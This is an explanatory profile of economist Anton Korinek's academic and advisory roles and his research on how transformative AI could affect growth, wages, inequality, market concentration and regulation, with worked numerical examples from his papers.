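# Anton Korinek's roles at the University of Virginia, GovAI, Brookings and Anthropic

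## Korinek's turn to AI and his post at the University of Virginia

Anton Korinek is an economist from Austria who studies how advanced artificial intelligence could affect growth, wages and inequality. He joined the University of Virginia in 2018. While teaching there, he took on roles at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford, and at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In 2025 he joined the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. He has since taken leave from the university to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, according to Buie-Moltz (2026) in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*.

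### From financial crises to AI

Korinek worked in IT and finance for several years before training as an international macroeconomist, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. He received his PhD from Columbia University in 2007 for a dissertation on dollar borrowing in emerging markets. His CV (Korinek 2021) lists Joseph Stiglitz, the Nobel laureate who later became his co-author, on the dissertation committee. He then taught at the University of Maryland until 2013 and at Johns Hopkins until 2018. He studied financial crises and what governments can do to prevent them, particularly controls on money moving across borders, and the crash of 2008 put this expertise in demand.

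In *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, an interview published by the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, Korinek traced his move to AI back to a teenage interest in the brain and a university course on neural networks. For years he only read about the field. In the early 2010s AI systems began to beat people at recognising images, and he started to think that human-level AI might come sooner than most expected. He decided to change subject after his first child was born in 2015, because he concluded that AI would shape his children's lives. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that before he joined the University of Virginia, Korinek warned his future colleagues that "I am shifting my research towards AI", and they supported him.

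These recollections date from about a decade later, but documents from his Johns Hopkins years support the order of events. A biography from that time, the Museum of American Finance's *Anton Korinek*, already describes his most recent research as being on automation, AI and inequality, and also mentions his older work on capital controls.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do, at human level or better. Transformative AI is a broader term for AI powerful enough to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because this term is defined by effects, a system could qualify while failing at some things people find easy. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all production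 would reduce the labour share steeply.

### Two papers, six years apart

In December 2017, Korinek was still at Johns Hopkins and was studying who gains and who loses from AI. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, call income distribution the primary economic challenge that AI poses. They had presented the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, and it appeared as a book chapter in 2019.

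Korinek and Stiglitz first imagine that people could insure themselves against AI before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors. The inventors would then owe the workers a payout, and everyone would welcome the new technology. No such market exists, partly because nobody can write a contract on a machine that hasn't been invented. Taxes and transfers to displaced workers therefore substitute for the missing insurance, and Korinek and Stiglitz count them as a gain in efficiency. This is a clever answer to economists who treat redistribution as interference with the market, but it shows only that compensation would be desirable, and they leave the politics of achieving it to others.

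A simple model follows, in which one machine can replace one worker. At first, each new machine adds to output but also shifts income from labour to traditional capital. In the long run, investment in machines can reproduce labour. Factors that nobody can reproduce, such as land, then limit growth, and their owners collect the gains. Since the supply of these factors is fixed, a government can tax them without discouraging production and use the money to compensate workers.

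The paper covers AGI only in its last part, which the two economists call somewhat speculative. There they imagine AI systems that compete with people for land and energy, and suggest barring humans from selling their share of such resources. A few months later, in slides for a Washington conference titled *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) set out the view that AGI would make human labour redundant. They noted that "this would change everything", but said that the technology was clearly not there yet. Korinek was therefore interested in AGI before he moved to Virginia, even if it was not yet the centre of his work.

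In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, published in March 2024, Korinek and Suh examine what happens to output and wages as machines approach the point where they can do everything. They break work into "atomistic tasks", which are much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and reading students' facial expressions. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs for each. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but ranks far above adding up a spreadsheet, which is near the bottom.

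A frontier moves up this ranking at an exponential pace, much as computer chips have improved. Below the frontier either a machine or a person can do a task, and above it only a person can. Output combines all the tasks:

Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

y(i) is the amount of work done on tasks of complexity i, Φ(i) is the share of tasks no more complex than i, and A is general productivity. The number σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh generally set it below one, which makes tasks complements, so a surplus of finished spreadsheets does not make up for a lack of nurses.

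Wages depend on which input is scarce. Suppose machines can do a share Φ of tasks, and the economy has K units of capital and L units of labour. As long as Φ is below K/(K+L), workers are scarce relative to the tasks that only they can do, and they earn more than a machine does. Once Φ passes that threshold, there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks. Some have to take up work that machines also do, where a worker is worth only as much as a machine.

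In an invented example, there are three units of capital for every unit of labour, σ is 0.5 and A is 1. With no automation, the wage is 1. With half of all tasks automated, it rises to 2.25 because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. With three quarters automated, the wage is back to 1, although output is four times its starting level, and the labour share has fallen from 100% to 25%. Further automation changes none of these figures if capital stays fixed.

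But capital also grows. Automation raises the return on investment, so people build more machines and K/(K+L) rises, which makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If the ranking of tasks has no top and a thick enough tail of hard tasks, capital can keep up and wages may rise forever. If the tail is too thin, wages eventually collapse. If the ranking has a top, machines reach it in finite time and Φ then equals one. No finite amount of capital can raise K/(K+L) to one, so saving more cannot prevent wages from collapsing. The argument for a top is that the human brain has finite computing capacity.

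Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and output and wages both grow about as they have over the past century. Two AGI scenarios reach full automation in 20 years and in five, a range they took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In these scenarios, growth is up to ten times faster, and wages collapse as full automation nears. In the fourth, a burst of automation affects office work but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages crash, then recover once investment has caught up.

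Labour economists usually reply to such stories that technology creates new jobs as it destroys old ones. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new occupation, but it consists of drafting, reading and judging, which people already did. Their answer is persuasive if machines can also learn to combine the tasks. Otherwise, the ranking may have a longer tail than its listed tasks suggest.

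None of the four cases is a forecast, because the outcome depends on the shape of the ranking, which the model takes as given. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek summarised the scenarios for readers interested in policy and concluded that outcomes differ so starkly that policy has to be able to adapt. In the model, slowing automation would bring workers significant gains but reduce output by a growing fraction. A society that reserved enough work for humans, such as that of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even after machines became able to do it.

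### What kind of tie

The title page of the 2024 paper gives its affiliations as the University of Virginia, Brookings and GovAI. That line doesn't show who paid for what. Korinek's CV doesn't make this much clearer, because it lists his professorship, GovAI role, Brookings fellowship and a year in Vienna under the single heading "Academic Positions and Affiliations" (Korinek, 2024).

The type of role matters for judging influence. An employee performs duties for a salary. A fellowship gives a scholar a title and a platform, often for a fixed term, and a nonresident fellow keeps a main job elsewhere while publishing or speaking under the think tank's name. An affiliate is linked to an institute by name and collaboration but works for someone else. An unpaid adviser offers opinions to an organisation without joining its staff. Someone on leave keeps a post without performing its duties and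 may draw a salary from another employer. One can ask of each of Korinek's roles what it gave him, what he owed in return, which work carries the institution's name, and whether he already had the agenda when he arrived.

### The Virginia professorship

The University of Virginia hired Korinek as an associate professor in 2018 and made him a full professor in 2021, with a joint post in the Department of Economics and the Darden School of Business. His main duties were teaching and research. He told the Complexity Science Hub that the university grants a year of research leave after five years of teaching, and he spent his in Vienna in 2024–25. He also teaches an online course, "The Economics of AI," on Coursera.

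At Virginia, Korinek found the Human and Machine Intelligence Group, made up of researchers from several disciplines who study AI. He told Cole that the group helped him keep up with the technology and gave him company outside economics. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published a grant of $109,564 to the university for his research on transformative AI, under the heading *University of Virginia* (2025).

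Later that year he launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, or EconTAI. The Richmond Fed, the regional arm of the US central bank, dates the launch to August 2025, though Korinek (2025) already listed himself as faculty director in a July CV. The College of Arts & Sciences supported the launch, and the economists Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood joined him, according to UVA Arts & Sciences' *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People*. The college billed EconTAI as the first research centre devoted to preparing the economy for AI that may match or exceed human intelligence. Korinek more modestly called it a research group in Columbia Economics' *Alumni Spotlight*. The Future of Life Institute's grant came half a year before the launch and went to his research, so it is better not to count the institute among EconTAI's founding funders.

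EconTAI also runs workshops across the university in which staff and students from any field plan for scenarios of rapid AI progress and work out what these would mean for their subject. Korinek's CV and UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek* give his title at EconTAI as "Faculty Director", while Cole, writing in September 2026, gives it as "Faculty Co-Director". Korinek had gone on leave by then, so he may have begun to share the job, but it is just as possible that Cole's title is imprecise.

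Korinek had chosen AI as his subject about three years before he arrived at the University of Virginia, and he said so when the university hired him. His narrower focus on AGI sharpened while he was there, and by 2025 the university was supporting that work under its own name.

### An agenda for other economists

Korinek did some of his work as a Virginia professor with colleagues and funding from other universities. In August 2025 he completed a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. The three urge economists to study the consequences of transformative AI before it arrives, and they review the available tools: theoretical models, new economic indicators, measures of welfare, task-by-task assessments of what AI can do, and simulations with AI agents. The agenda drew on a March 2024 workshop at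 Asilomar, California, and funding came from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, where Korinek has been a fellow since 2024.

The same three, with Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR, organised a public statement titled "We Must Act Now" in July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed it at the outset. Buie-Moltz, writing for the Darden School, traced many of its ideas to a conference the school had held in December 2025, where Korinek gave the closing keynote. That account is fair but incomplete, because Korinek had been asking the statement's questions since he was at Johns Hopkins, and he was working for Anthropic by the time it appeared.

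### Automating AI research

Virginia has a stronger claim to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which lists Korinek as the last of four authors. The same four wrote a column for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which lists his position at Anthropic but notes that he did the research while at Virginia.

The idea they test goes back to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. Economists later reduced it to one equation for the growth of machine capability A:

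dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

If φ is negative, each improvement is harder to achieve than the last and the growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is positive, capability reaches infinity in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. In a real economy, growth would hit a physical limit first, so the result is best read as a sign of very rapid acceleration.

Davidson and colleagues replace the single number φ with a network of research sectors. In the technological loop, progress in chips helps research on software, better software helps research on chips, and both raise output in the wider economy. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computing power and more research. Both loops are counteracted by ideas getting harder to find, and growth turns explosive when the two together outweigh this effect.

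In the model, whether growth becomes explosive depends only on the labour share, the rate at which returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. The labour share measures how much of production still depends on people, the one input that investment cannot multiply. With published estimates for the returns to research, the threshold for explosive growth is 13% of tasks if automation spreads evenly across sectors. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

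The 13% figure is surprisingly low, and it depends on a strong assumption. The four economists set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly one, which keeps slow human tasks from becoming a bottleneck. In his 2024 paper with Suh, Korinek had generally set it below one. This choice is central to a current dispute. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Davidson and colleagues with Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who keep the elasticity below one and find that labour, which improves only slowly, holds growth back even when AI can automate both production and research. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. That shifts the argument from the threshold to the speed of automation, which the 13% figure does not measure.

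The explosion may still be many decades away if the loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold. In the paper's simulation, which uses recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. This calculation leaves out bottlenecks, according to the column. In September 2026, Korinek told Cole that full automation of AI research might bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years". He did not explain the assumptions behind that number in the interview. It may come from a different run of the model or from more optimistic inputs, so six years is the safer figure to quote.

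A separate objection concerns how long each round of a feedback loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, argues that a true singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, because the time per round must shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without that. Rounds might become very short for software, but chip research, which heavily influences the 13% result, still requires time to build factories.

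## His work for the Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI began in 2016 as a research group at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the long-term prospects of civilisation. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director Ben Garfinkel recalls the founding premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. That premise was speculative when the most impressive systems played Go and Atari games.

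By 2020 the group had nine core researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. Most of them worked on subjects not closely related to Korinek's, such as China's AI policy, public opinion and international security, but two projects were closer to his work. One was the "windfall clause", a promise by AI developers to share their profits if those profits became a very large part of the world economy. The other was an essay by Garfinkel on whether economic history points towards ever faster growth. In its annual report for that year, GovAI thanked three funders: the foundation Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, which later paid for some of Korinek's research at Virginia.

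GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and relaunched as a nonprofit that October. Garfinkel, then acting director, wrote that leaving the university made it easier to hire and raise money, and GovAI had already raised $3.8 million for the coming years. A larger charity acted as its fiscal sponsor until 2024, when GovAI set up its own legal entities in the United States and Britain.

### From affiliate to economics lead

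The 2020 report listed Korinek as an affiliate, and a GovAI host still introduced him as a "research affiliate" in May 2021. By 1 March 2022 he was GovAI's "Economics and AI Lead", the title it used that day when it announced the release of his free Coursera course on the economics of AI. GovAI called him "Economics of AI Lead" in October 2023 and in its May 2024 staff list.

Korinek probably wasn't a GovAI employee, despite his title. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) places him in a core research team that mixed staff with academics who were "heavily integrated" but not officially employed. The report doesn't specify who belonged to which group, but it describes Sam Manning, hired in 2023, as GovAI's first staff researcher on the impacts of labour automation. Korinek had been working on that subject under a GovAI title since at least 2022, so the description makes little sense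 if he was on the staff.

GovAI published no list of his duties. Judging by its reports, he wrote papers, hosted other economists and spoke to policymakers. At least ten of the more than sixty outputs that GovAI lists for 2023 and early 2024 carry his name. Some of these also belonged to other institutions. For example, GovAI counts his testimony to a US Senate forum on AI and employment as part of its own policy engagement, but links to a copy on the Brookings website. It also listed the Coursera course among its output for 2021. Its 2020 report includes, under publications by affiliates, a paper he wrote with a Virginia colleague on the costs of COVID-19 infections. A work's inclusion in these lists therefore shows GovAI's tie to him but is weak evidence of who commissioned the work.

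Korinek left the role at some point between around October 2024 and November 2026, but no end date is public. A Joint Vienna Institute biography, apparently from October 2024, still gives the title, while later biographies omit it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists two outputs with his name, and the report for 2025 lists none. Neither report mentions a departure. He is absent from their staff profiles, but these cover only senior leaders and board members. By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page did not list him among its staff or affiliates.

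### Inequality and explosive growth in one series

Korinek's most visible work for GovAI was a webinar series that he helped to start. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, opened the first webinar in May 2020. The transcript, GovAI's *Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, and Joseph Stiglitz on COVID-19*, records that the two came to work together after Dafoe noticed Korinek's paper with Stiglitz on AI and income distribution. Korinek's research on the subject therefore led to his affiliation with GovAI.

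Dafoe told the audience that the series would cover mass job losses, extreme inequality, rapidly accelerating growth and human control of highly intelligent machines. Korinek, who moderated, started with the pandemic, which had destroyed hundreds of millions of jobs within weeks. He asked what a society that might one day lose jobs to automation could learn from it.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT replied that the share of US national income going to workers had fallen by almost ten percentage points in about fifteen years, after adjusting for changes in the mix of industries. He mainly blamed automation, and thought some of it was wasteful because the tax code subsidised machines while taxing labour. Diane Coyle of Cambridge was more worried about the growing power of large technology companies. Stiglitz pointed out that employers had another reason to buy robots because robots can't catch the coronavirus.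 Nobody on the panel treated the outcome as inevitable, and Acemoglu and Stiglitz wanted governments to steer research towards technology that helps workers.

Five months later, a seminar in the series covered economic growth. Ben Jones and Chad Jones, who has since moved to Anthropic, discussed whether the long run will bring an "Artificial Intelligence Explosion or an Empty Planet", according to GovAI's *AI Governance Seminars*. AI could speed up the discovery of ideas, or falling birth rates could leave too few people to discover them. Korinek and the economist Philip Trammell, who were writing a survey of the same question together, were discussants.

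Korinek covered both themes in May 2021, when he interviewed Stiglitz for GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*. The first half hour dealt with familiar topics such as unions, monopolies, bankruptcy law and the tax treatment of the rich. Korinek then asked Stiglitz to assume that AI able to do substantially everything human workers do would arrive by 2100, and to say what would happen to growth, the labour share and inequality.

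Stiglitz replied that the outcome would depend on institutions. He said everyone could gain if there were competition and redistributive taxes, but otherwise a few people might own the technology while the rest lived in "a new kind of serfdom". But he thought this future was far away, and he opposed a universal basic income for the next 30 or 40 years because the shift to clean energy would need all available workers. When Korinek asked whether faster progress in AI would change his mind, Stiglitz said he still could not see a surplus of labour in that period.

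Korinek and his former teacher agreed about redistribution but disagreed about how long workers would stay scarce. If workers stay scarce for decades, a basic income can wait, and good jobs are the better goal. Korinek has since moved further from his former teacher's view. In a roundup for the Darden School of Business, he wrote that human labour might become largely redundant "within the current decade", which made a basic income more urgent. He had presented a report on this "non-existent" future of work at GovAI in October 2022.

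Korinek hosted the event when Acemoglu returned in October 2023 to discuss *Power and Progress*, his book with Simon Johnson on who has benefited from new technology over the past thousand years. In March of that year, GovAI had hosted a talk by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, on how quickly AI might take off. Davidson and Korinek later co-wrote their paper on automated AI research, though there is no record of whether they met through GovAI.

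### What the survey with Trammell found

Trammell worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which published *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* as a working paper before it appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics*. Trammell and Korinek survey dozens of models in a common framework to see which assumptions about AI would break either of two long-standing patterns in industrialised countries: fairly steady growth in output per person, and a fairly steady share of output going to workers.

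In the simplest version, output Y comes from capital K and labour L:

Y = [ (AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

A and B measure how productive each unit of capital and labour is. The number ρ determines how well machines can replace people. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Here σ describes substitution between capital and labour as a whole, whereas in Korinek's later model with Suh it describes substitution between tasks.

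In a hypothetical economy, capital and labour contribute equally, output is 100 and workers earn 50. Effective capital, AK, then rises tenfold, while the number of workers and their productivity stay the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output | Labour share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (machines need people) | 182 | 91% | 165 |
| 1 | 316 | 50% | 158 |
| 2 (machines replace people fairly well) | 433 | 24% | 104 |
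| Infinite (perfect replacement) | 550 | 9% | 50 |

The better machines can replace people, the more the economy produces and the smaller the share that goes to workers. Yet total wages don't fall in any of the four cases. With σ at 2, workers earn twice as much as before, even though their share has halved. Pay can therefore rise while labour's share falls, though people often confuse the two.

If capital keeps growing and the elasticity σ is below one, labour becomes a bottleneck. Output in the example can never exceed 200, however many machines the economy has, so AI brings a one-time gain. Workers end up with nearly all the income, and further growth has to come from making people more productive.

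When σ is above one, there is no such ceiling, and machines can sustain growth by producing more machines. The growth rate approaches the savings rate times the output of a unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. If people save 25% of income, each unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year and 5% of capital wears out annually, the economy grows at 5%. The labour share falls towards zero. Wages still rise if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, but stagnate if they are perfect ones. Wages may fall if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, a danger Korinek and Stiglitz described in their first paper together.

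Growth becomes explosive if the machines also keep improving. In the example, doubling the output of each unit of capital raises growth from 5% to 15%, and doubling it again raises growth to 35%. The growth rate can rise without limit, but output is still finite at every date. Output generally heads towards infinity by a particular date only if AI also does research, which creates the kind of feedback loop that Korinek later modelled with Davidson.

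Automating research need not hurt workers. If AI did the research while ordinary production still depended on people, wages could grow explosively along with output. The labour share collapses when machines replace people in production. The effect of very fast growth on pay therefore depends on which kind of work AI automates.

The survey gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and evidence on σ is of limited help. Most estimates put σ below one, the case in which labour is the bottleneck, but they are based on past technologies such as tractors and computers. AI that could do everything a worker does would change σ itself. The survey is most useful for showing which assumptions lead to which results, so that readers can identify the assumption they disagree about.

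### Eight challenges and a crowded byline

Three years later, Korinek turned from models to policy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) lists eight challenges that governments would face if AI reached the level of AGI. The first is inequality and income distribution. Most people live on their wages, so a society in which labour loses its value would need another way to distribute income. The second is education, because much of it prepares people for jobs that may disappear. The third is social and political stability, which large and sudden job losses could undermine.

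The fourth challenge is macroeconomic policy, since central banks and finance ministries would face unfamiliar patterns of growth, employment and tax revenue. The fifth is antitrust and market regulation, which he had already written about with Jai Vipra. The sixth is intellectual property, including how to reward the people whose work AI systems learn from. The seventh is environmental effects, including AI's energy use. The eighth and last is global AI governance, meaning cooperation between countries that compete over the technology and may benefit from it very unequally.

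The paper works well as an agenda for economists but is less useful to a minister who has to choose among policies. A shortage of tax revenue and a breakdown of political order are not equally serious, and some remedies conflict. Breaking up large AI companies, for instance, might lower prices but make it harder to coordinate on safety.

The paper's byline lists GovAI among several institutions, and GovAI's 2025 report links to the paper among earlier work for its economists to build on. As with his paper with Suh, the byline does not show which institution shaped the work. Korinek studied inequality, the first of the eight challenges, before he had any known tie to GovAI. Global governance was GovAI's field, but an economist who expected AGI might well have taken up the subject without GovAI's influence.

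His papers on regulating the most capable AI models are better evidence that GovAI widened his interests. In 2023 he and 23 others, led by GovAI's Markus Anderljung, published a paper on "frontier" models whose dangerous abilities may emerge unexpectedly. It proposed safety standards and considered requiring developers to hold a licence. He also contributed to a GovAI report arguing that some future models may be too risky to release openly. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an opinion article he and Anderljung wrote for the website Lawfare in 2024, called for strong oversight and reporting requirements for such models. Korinek's earlier papers on AI had dealt with who gains and who loses from machines that work as intended. He wrote these later ones, about machines that could endanger the public, with specialists in that subject.

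## His fellowship at the Brookings Center on Regulation and Markets

On August 25, 2021, the Brookings Institution announced that Korinek was one of ten scholars to receive a David M. Rubenstein Fellowship, a two-year award for early- and mid-career researchers. David Rubenstein, a Brookings trustee and co-founder of the investment firm Carlyle, supports the programme with a gift. Brookings (2021) promised the fellows time to think and to produce "meaningful work that makes a difference", but listed no specific duties.

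Brookings wrote that Korinek studied how to steer AI towards shared prosperity and prepare society for its transformative potential. He was already doing this research when he became a fellow. By then he was also a GovAI affiliate and advised the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found. The fellowship gave him time and a Washington platform to continue his research.

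His later titles are less clear. A two-year term starting at the announcement would have ended in August 2023, but the *Journal of Democracy* still called him the David M. Rubenstein Fellow that October. The journal may have used an old biography, or the fellowship may have started late. Brookings's own pages are more reliable, and at an event there in April 2024 he introduced himself as a nonresident fellow. A later Brookings biography mentions his seat on Anthropic's advisory council, so it dates from 2025 or after. It calls him only "Expert" and doesn't list Brookings among his current positions.

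### A different audience from GovAI's

Korinek held his Brookings fellowship at the Center on Regulation and Markets, which publishes economic research on topics such as carbon pricing, financial technology and the future of work. According to Brookings' *About the Center*, its goal is regulation that protects consumers without overburdening firms. The Center also runs a series on the economics and regulation of AI and other emerging technologies. *Introducing the new series* lists policymakers, regulators and business executives among the intended readers and raises the question of whether and how to regulate these technologies.

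Like GovAI, the Center wanted to reach policymakers, but it started from regulatory economics rather than the long-term dangers of AI. The usual questions in that field are how a market fails and which rule would correct it. Korinek's papers for Brookings fit that approach, although his two roles overlapped heavily. GovAI lists all three papers discussed below on its website as Brookings working papers.

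Two of the three papers carry the Center's name and a series number on the title page. The third, on AI alignment, has no number on its May 2022 version, but Brookings's page for it shows that it belongs to the Center. It is the only one in which Korinek acknowledges financial support from the Rubenstein programme, though he and his co-author had already received comments on it at a conference in spring 2021, before the fellowship began.

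### Whose goals an AI serves

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) ask whose goals those should be. They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others, and socially aligned if it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

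In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. The software could be identical, but the type of failure depends on his aims. If he sees the polarisation and carries on, the model is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed. If the polarisation dismays him, he gave the model too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed too.

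Direct alignment can fail even when the operator means well. In another example, Ted wants a CV screener free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The system still reproduces the bias by using names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. Ted has to fix his implementation. If Mark doesn't care about polarisation, fixing his model requires someone else to change his incentives or restrict what he may do.

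In economics, an externality is a cost imposed on people who never agreed to it. Korinek and Balwit count lost privacy and damaged democratic debate among the externalities of AI. They also include falling wages when automation reduces demand for workers. This allowed Korinek to treat inequality, his original concern, as an alignment problem.

However, society has no single set of goals to give a machine. Suppose three voters rank three policies as ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so voting produces no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual preferences avoids such problems in general, unless one person dictates the outcome. Korinek and Balwit respond that AI systems should at least follow the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is good. That is a sensible minimum, but it offers no guidance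 on the contested questions that take up most of regulators' time.

Their proposed remedies include impact assessments modelled on those for roads and pipelines, bans on the most harmful uses, and taxes where a ban would go too far. They want some rules to apply directly to AI systems as well as to the people who run them. A regulator can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than it can examine the separate decisions of many loan officers. Korinek had already proposed a new agency for advanced AI in a December 2021 Brookings report.

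### Phasing out work

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) consider what a society should do if machines become cheaper than people. They call labour economically redundant once a machine can do a person's work for less than it costs to keep that person alive. People could still find jobs at that point, but the jobs would not pay enough to live on. Megan Juelfs worked at Virginia's Darden School, which helped to fund the research.

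They estimate how long this might take once machines can do everything at some price. If the cost of such machines halves every two years, the wait in years is

2 × log₂(c_m / c_0)

where c_m is the cost of replacing a unit of labour in its most expensive use and c_0 is the cost of subsistence. With c_m at $1 billion and c_0 at $1,000, the answer is about 40 years. Starting from $1 million instead shortens it to 20, so a thousandfold difference in the initial price only halves the wait. The formula depends on costs continuing to halve at that pace, which computer chips managed for decades but robots may not.

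Some economists object that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, just as poor countries gain from trading with rich ones. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory guarantees gains from exchange but not a living wage. Even work that only humans can do might not keep wages up. If an economy needed one person to switch on the machines each morning, labour would still be essential, but an extra worker would add almost nothing to output.

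They then ask who should work. In their model, people value consumption above subsistence and they value free time. Someone with income T from sources other than work should take a job only if the wage exceeds a threshold:

w̄ = v′(1) / u′(T − c_0)

The numerator is the value of the first bit of leisure given up, and the denominator is the value of a little more consumption. If preferences are logarithmic in both leisure and consumption, the threshold is T minus c_0. A person who needs $10,000 to survive and receives $30,000 without working should then take a job only if working all available hours would pay more than $20,000. If the unearned income rises to $60,000, the threshold rises to $50,000.

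A planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight would therefore phase out work as machines produce more, starting with people whose work is least productive and least satisfying. Everyone would receive the same income, but the most productive would work longest and so be worse off than the rest. Korinek and Juelfs present this as an ideal that ignores incentives. In practice, talented people would have good reason to hide their talent.

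They also do not recommend rationing the remaining jobs or making benefits depend on work. People who enjoy their jobs enough could keep them even at a wage of zero. They think subsidizing work makes sense only if work brings benefits that workers overlook or that go to others, such as social ties and political stability. They cite evidence that losing a job harms health and families, whereas retirement on average makes people happier. This suggests that custom and status explain part of the harm, although retirees, unlike the unemployed, also have pensions and expected to stop working.

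For now, Korinek and Juelfs prefer benefits targeted at people in need. They calculated that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all federal revenue. If labour became redundant, most people would need support and targeting would serve no purpose. They therefore propose starting a small universal basic income now and tying it to the part of national income that does not come from work, so that no one has to predict when, or whether, labour will become redundant. For example, if national income doubled from 100 to 200 while workers' part fell from 60 to 40, non-labour income would rise from 40 to 160 and the payment would quadruple.

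Extending the payment to every country would be much harder. Even $100 a year for each of the world's 7.9 billion people would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. Korinek and Juelfs admit that no institution can currently raise or distribute such sums worldwide. Korinek told Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, that developing countries were more vulnerable because cheap labour is their main advantage in trade.

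### Why a few companies may dominate

If income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, the number of owners matters. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) studied the market for foundation models, the large AI models that underlie products such as ChatGPT and that companies can adapt to many tasks. Jai Vipra worked on the paper with a GovAI fellowship.

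Such a model is expensive to develop but cheap to run. In a revised draft, Vipra and Korinek (2024) cite an estimate of $630 million for developing Google's Gemini, about three quarters of it for computing power. That would be $630 per customer with a million customers and $6.30 with 100 million, so the largest company can charge the least and still cover its costs. It can also use the same model to edit text, check code and plan holidays, while a smaller rival has to pay for its own model. Access to chips, data and skilled staff adds to the advantage.

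Spending on computing power for leading models had been tripling each year. Vipra and Korinek observed that, if this continued, a single model might cost more than $1 trillion before the end of the decade. They call this extrapolation naive, and at their average growth rate, starting from Gemini's release in December 2023, the cost would not reach $1 trillion until late 2030. But even a much slower rise would exclude most competitors.

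They recommend both antitrust enforcement and regulation. Competition authorities should watch for prices set below cost to drive out rivals, purchases of promising start-ups, and exclusive deals such as the one that made Microsoft the sole cloud provider for OpenAI. Because competition may remain weak anyway, regulators might also treat the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on fair access, pricing, quality and safety. AI services should face the same laws as human ones. For example, the laws that bar loan officers from discriminating should also apply to a lender's software.

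In their 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek warned of a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. By early 2024 they had softened this to a tendency towards concentration. OpenAI and Google were then competing so fiercely that their prices barely covered running costs, and other companies were giving models away. Vipra and Korinek conceded that there would be little to worry about if this competition lasted. They expected rising development costs to end it, a reasonable forecast that the market had not yet confirmed.

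They also identified a conflict between competition and safety. Rivals may rush out products and neglect safety research, while a dominant firm can be more careful. But a dominant firm can also lobby its regulators more effectively, and a flaw in its model could spread through the whole economy.

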